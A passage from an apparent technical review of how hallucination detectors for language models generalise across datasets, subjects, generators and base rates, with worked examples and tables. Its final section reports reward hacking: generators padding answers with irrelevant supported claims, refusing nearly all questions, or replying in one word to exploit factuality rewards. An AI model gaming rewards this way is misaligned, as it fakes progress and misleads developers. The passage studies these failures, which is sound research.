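The overall score can exceed all three because the share of answers with hallucinations differs so much between tasks. Each task had 150 test answers, and about 123 of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The team built a "naïve classifier" that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and passes 197 of the 224 correct ones (88%). When a detector has only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of these two shares, here 0.71. Although this classifier doesn't use the content of the answer, it beat the SAPLMA probe (0.70) and came close to ReDeEP.

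Business descriptions are easy to recognise because their prompts contain JSON, a data format full of brackets and field names. A logistic regression on LLaMA-2's last layer identified these prompts perfectly. A probe trained on all of RAGTruth can therefore raise its score by responding to the format. The team's own logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.80 overall but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task.

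The team then trained five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. The format shortcut no longer helped, because SQuAD contains only one task. Losing that shortcut can't explain the whole drop, because the logistic probe had scored 0.69 on RAGTruth's own questions and lost that advantage too, so whatever it had learned from those answers was also specific to the dataset.

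ReDeEP failed in a similar way when only its settings changed. On Dolly, another set of answers with sources, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. The generator's hidden states were the same in both runs, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

### New subjects

Some researchers look for signs of hallucination in individual neurons, the units inside a language model's layers. Vaddi and Vaddi (*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, 2026) measured each neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the size of its output weights. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, which leaves a small set of "hallucination neurons". They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five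 models.

| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morality | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

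The average is 0.78 within a dataset and 0.56 across datasets. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. The experiment can't establish this, because the task changes along with the subject. The finance questions are about the sentiment of a phrase from the news, the moral ones about how to judge an action, and the code ones about whether a function has a security flaw. Vaddi and Vaddi also count any wrong answer as a hallucination, although misjudging the tone of a phrase is a very different kind of error from inventing a birthplace.

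Law and science are the only pair of domains with much transfer between them. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both involve structured reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that both datasets are multiple-choice tests and the other four aren't.

A few transfers were far below chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, meaning it usually rated correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors. This could happen if the classifier relied on neurons that encode the answer itself. Both tasks have two possible answers, and if the model's mistakes are mostly "yes" on code and mostly "no" on morality, those neurons will predict errors in opposite directions. Some of the test sets were also tiny, with as few as 26 answers. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points,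 so they seem to mark errors rather than cause them.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, ran a cleaner test of a new subject. They trained probes on three sets of general questions and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, so the task stayed much the same. They suspected that ordinary probes rely on information about the question's topic. Their method takes the hidden state at the end of the question, h_Q, and the one at the end of the answer, h_A, and removes from h_A the part that points in the direction of h_Q:

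v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / (h_Q · h_Q)] h_Q

For example, if h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 1), then v is (0, 1). A small neural network receives v from several layers, and a second version also receives h_Q. The table shows AUROC on BioASQ, first for probes trained on BioASQ and then for probes trained only on general questions.

| Generator | SAPLMA | v only | v and h_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 0.76 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 0.71 |
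| Llama-2-7B | 0.79 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.82 → 0.55 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.83 → 0.64 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.86 → 0.74 |

SAPLMA lost between 0.17 and 0.26, while the probe on v alone lost about 0.02. Adding the question gave the best results on familiar data but much larger losses on unfamiliar data.

SAPLMA's failure is best explained by its learning to recognise the style of question, which would not help with biomedicine. It did well after training on BioASQ, so the generators' hidden states held a usable signal about biomedical answers. But on the general training data, a probe could do quite well from question style alone, because hallucination rates seem to have differed widely between datasets. Some of the weakest detectors in the study have identical F1 scores on Llama-2's answers, as they would if they flagged every answer. If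 they did, their scores imply that about 13% of the answers on TriviaQA were hallucinated, compared with about 65% on Natural Questions.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one new subject and one random seed. All four datasets also pair questions with answers, and subtracting the question's direction may help less with summaries, where the request is nearly always the same.

### New generators

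A new generator causes a more basic problem for a probe. The probe's weights apply to numbered positions in the hidden state, and position 1,203 in a Llama model doesn't correspond to position 1,203 in a Qwen model, because each network learns to arrange information in its own way during training.

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight generators from three families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and seven benchmarks. They trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third. Four earlier types of trained probe averaged between 0.49 and 0.52, so nothing they had learned transferred. The best untrained method averaged 0.71 to 0.74.

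The same kind of probe can work very well when it is trained on the generator it will be tested on. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B's own responses to requests that required software tools, and its AUROC was 0.93. In Deng and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, with no Llama model in the training data, it was 0.54. The generator's knowledge was the same in both cases, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so neither explains the drop. The probe failed because the numbers in its input no longer had the same meaning as in training.

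Deng and colleagues' own detector, CHORD, divides each hidden state into blocks and measures the similarity and distance between blocks from different tokens and layers. These relations can stay the same when the generator changes. For example, if two networks stored the same information but their coordinates were rotated relative to each other, the numbers in their vectors would differ but the distances between vectors would not. A neural network then learns which patterns in the blocks and their relations accompany hallucinations. Each training step holds out one of the source generators and favours changes that also improve results on it.

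CHORD's average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.83 on the Llama and Qwen models. On Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.79, and it fell to 0.71 without the held-out generators and to 0.69 without the learned relations. Only the generator was new in these tests, so they don't show how CHORD would perform on a new generator and a new subject together.

Retraining a probe for each generator avoids the mismatch between generators' hidden-state coordinates, but some generators' errors are still harder to detect than others'. Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark fits every trained detector separately to each generator and dataset. On RAGTruth, a probe called PRISM had an AUROC of 0.80 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, while another, SEP, fell from 0.74 to 0.51. Scores also vary between datasets, even for methods that read only text. One version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics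 and 0.53 on its answers to questions about scientific theorems. A low score on a new dataset may therefore mean only that the dataset is hard, so a fair measure of transfer compares the detector with one trained on the new data.

### How trained text readers transfer

A detector that reads text does not depend on the coordinates of a generator's internal representations, so it can be applied to any generator's output. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested several such detectors on nine sets of outputs in which people had marked the hallucinated spans. The sets contain 6,461 outputs in total and cover six tasks, including translation and biographies. Where the original task had no source text, GPT-5 retrieved one.

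The table shows span F1 for four detectors on five of the sets. LettuceDetect and the Llama-2 model were trained on RAGTruth, and PsiloQA was trained on synthetic answers. GPT-5-mini is a prompted model that reasons before it answers.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | Mu-SHROOM questions | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Summaries by older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
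| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| PsiloQA | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The two detectors trained on RAGTruth score highest on that dataset but much lower on others. Huang and Lane found that the Llama-2 model and PsiloQA mark about as much text as was hallucinated in their training data, regardless of the input. Hallucinations are rare in RAGTruth's summaries, so the Llama-2 model marks too little text in other summaries. PsiloQA marks too much, because 96% of its training examples contained a hallucination.

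Huang and Lane's way of calculating F1 makes these differences look larger. They average it over outputs, and an output without hallucinations appears to score 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. Only about 18% of RAGTruth's answers to questions contain a hallucination, so a detector that never marked anything would score about 0.82 there, well above GPT-5-mini and almost level with LettuceDetect. The same detector would score about 0.09 on the summaries by older models, 91% of which contain a hallucination. Much of the apparent loss in transfer therefore comes from a misplaced threshold combined with a new base rate, and a developer could recover part of it with a small labelled sample from the new setting.

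AlignScore, which labels whole sentences, had an F1 of 0.70 on summaries but 0.29 on descriptions of structured data. Huang and Lane suggest that AlignScore had never encountered JSON records in training and so treated sentences based on them as unsupported, even though the evidence was in its input.

Annotators' standards also differ between the sets. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked spans, and GPT-5.4 reviewed these and attributed 64% to annotator mistakes. That figure is probably too high, since GPT-5.4 is closely related to GPT-5-mini and may make the same errors.

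Detectors that read text seem to lose less performance than probes on new data, although Huang and Lane's F1 scores aren't directly comparable with the probes' AUROC scores. Most of the probes above fell to chance on a new dataset or generator, while MiniCheck-7B averages well above chance across the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact, and FactKB did well on scientific texts from outside its training domain. The text-reading detectors probably do better because the source supplies the facts about a new subject.

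### Changes in the base rate

Precision falls as hallucinations become rarer, even if a detector is as good as ever at telling the two kinds of output apart. If π is the base rate, s the sensitivity (another name for recall) and c the specificity (the share of correct outputs that the detector passes), then

precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)]

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs and a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

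| Base rate | Hallucinated outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7,440 | 70 | 99% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 2.5% | 200 | 975 | 17% |

In many benchmarks, close to 50% of outputs are hallucinated. A detector whose flags are right nearly nine times in ten on such a benchmark would, with the same error rates, be wrong in seven of every ten flags in a product where 5% of outputs are hallucinated.

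If a detector's scores are accurate probabilities at the old base rate, a developer can correct them for the new one. At a base rate of 50%, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the output is hallucinated. At a base rate of 5%, the odds before looking at the output are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, or a probability of 0.17. An output now needs an original score above 0.95 to be more likely hallucinated than not. This correction assumes that hallucinated outputs look the same in both settings and that correct outputs do too. It also lowers recall, because fewer hallucinations score above the stricter threshold.

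The highest and lowest rates in the table come from *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026). Cherif had four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) answer 50 questions from each of three datasets. The hallucination rate was 93% on TruthfulQA (186 of 200 answers), 74% on Natural Questions, and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (5 of 200). The ARC-Challenge rate is surprisingly low for such small models. The labels depend on automatic matching with reference answers, which may have missed some errors.

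Cherif took six detection methods, most of them untrained, chose the threshold for each that gave the best F1 on one dataset, and applied it to the others. Thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA or Natural Questions gave an average F1 of 0.06 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.05 for flagging every answer. Choosing the threshold on ARC-Challenge itself raised F1 to only 0.19, and even that figure is unreliable because there were only five hallucinations to find.

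The detectors also did no better than flagging every answer in transfer between the two datasets with high base rates. Their F1 scores were much higher there, at 0.82 and 0.85, but flagging every answer would score 0.85 on Natural Questions and 0.96 on TruthfulQA. The thresholds were clearly wrong for ARC-Challenge, but new thresholds alone wouldn't have made these detectors good, since the best had an AUROC of only 0.69 over all 600 answers.

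### Customer-service and legal chatbots

Published tests on data from working products are rare, partly because companies seldom release their customers' conversations. An early example is *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild* (Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues, 2024), which used conversations from a bank, a credit union, a telecom provider and a financial software company. All four used a language model and retrieved articles to answer customers. Open models wrote new replies for about 50 conversations per company, and three experts labelled the sentences.

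About half of the 1,575 labelled sentences made no checkable claim. They were questions, small talk or offers such as "we can look into that for you". Most detectors have only two labels, supported and unsupported, and neither fits such sentences. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore trained two DeBERTa encoders, one to remove these sentences and one to compare the rest with the articles.

The table gives average F1 on unsupported sentences for the second step alone, with the uncheckable sentences already removed.

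| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on public and company data | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on the same data | 0.91 |
| Google's T5 model for checking consistency | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.83 |
| Vectara's HHEM | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa, trained only on NLI | 0.74 |

Between 52% and 69% of the checkable sentences were unsupported, depending on the company. Flagging every checkable sentence would give an average F1 of about 0.75, so HHEM's 0.80 is only slightly better than that baseline and RoBERTa's 0.74 is no better. The fine-tuned encoder's lead is real but may be inflated. The test covered only about 150 sentences, and the researchers split the data by sentence, so parts of the same conversation could appear in both the training and test sets.

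With both steps combined, the encoders had an F1 of 0.85 on unsupported sentences, compared with 0.60 for GPT-3.5 when it had to choose among all three labels. Zimmerman and colleagues also found that an encoder trained only on public datasets did well on the companies' data, and that adding company data improved it further. An encoder trained only on company data did equally well there but failed on the public datasets. This may be because the company data was small and its inputs were short, averaging 106 to 322 tokens, compared with 1,219 for those from FActScore. Longer inputs produced more errors in every model they examined. Missing facts are unlikely to be the reason, because every example came with a source.

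*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested two well-known detectors, LettuceDetect and HHEM, on a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. Legal experts held 115 conversations with it, averaging about seven turns and four hallucinations. LettuceDetect found 97% of the hallucinations, but only 31% of its flags were right. HHEM found 98%, and 28% of its flags were right. The paper's own system, a series of prompts to GPT-4o-mini, found 94%, and 54% of its flags were right.

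Many of the false alarms were sentences that no legal document could support, such as polite offers, follow-up questions and common-sense remarks. A stricter threshold might remove some of them, but a detector that checks only for support may give an offer to draft a complaint the same score as an invented phone number, since the retrieved documents support neither. LettuceDetect was trained on a different task, with answers and summaries in which nearly every sentence makes a claim. A first step like Zimmerman and colleagues' would therefore suit this chatbot better than a new threshold.

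Missing evidence probably added to the false alarms. HHEM and LettuceDetect score one turn at a time, so they can wrongly flag details the user gave earlier in the conversation. Anaokar and colleagues' system receives a summary of the conversation and twice as many retrieved documents, but it still flagged an email address the user had supplied.

The comparison also favours their system, because annotators worked from its output, marking each flag as right or wrong and adding any errors they noticed it had missed. They could easily have overlooked a subtle error that only LettuceDetect had caught, and its correct detection would then have counted as a false alarm.

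### Detectors used as training rewards

When developers use a detector's score as a reward, training tends to produce more outputs that score well without being better. A reward model built by Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu showed signs of this. Training the generator on truthfulness alone made its long answers more accurate but much less complete.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026) repeated five published methods for training generators to be more factual. Most of these methods take their rewards from claim-checking pipelines or reference answers rather than trained detectors, but a trained detector's verdicts could be used in the same formulas. They applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B and tested the results on two sets of short questions and two sets of requests for long answers. The only significant improvements over the original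 model were in two cases on long answers.

One method, FactGRPO, includes this term in its reward:

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. If 80% of the claims are supported, an answer with 5 claims earns 4/6, or 0.67, and one with 50 claims earns 40/51, or 0.78. A generator can therefore increase its reward by writing more, even if it becomes no more accurate. The claims don't have to be relevant either. After training, 36% of the biographies contained supported claims that had nothing to do with the request. The usual factuality measures have the same weakness. When Amatya and colleagues left irrelevant claims out of the scoring, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers.

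Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the generator has a probability q of being right, answering earns 3q − 1 points on average, so it scores higher than declining only when q is above two thirds. On hard questions, declining is nearly always better. In some training runs, the model ended up refusing almost everything. The version KnowRL's developers released declines most SimpleQA questions, and its published score rises because the measure leaves refusals out.

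A third method, FAITH, derived its rewards from short reference answers. Its generator learned to reply in one word, even when asked for a biography.

In these failures, the generators exploited the formulas that turn verdicts on claims into a reward. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this, because padding or silence would still earn a higher reward if the checker were right about every claim. A new threshold wouldn't help with the irrelevant claims, because they are supported. Amatya and colleagues gave FactGRPO only about a tenth of its published training, so the full amount might still produce a real improvement, but longer training also gives a generator more opportunity to exploit the formula.
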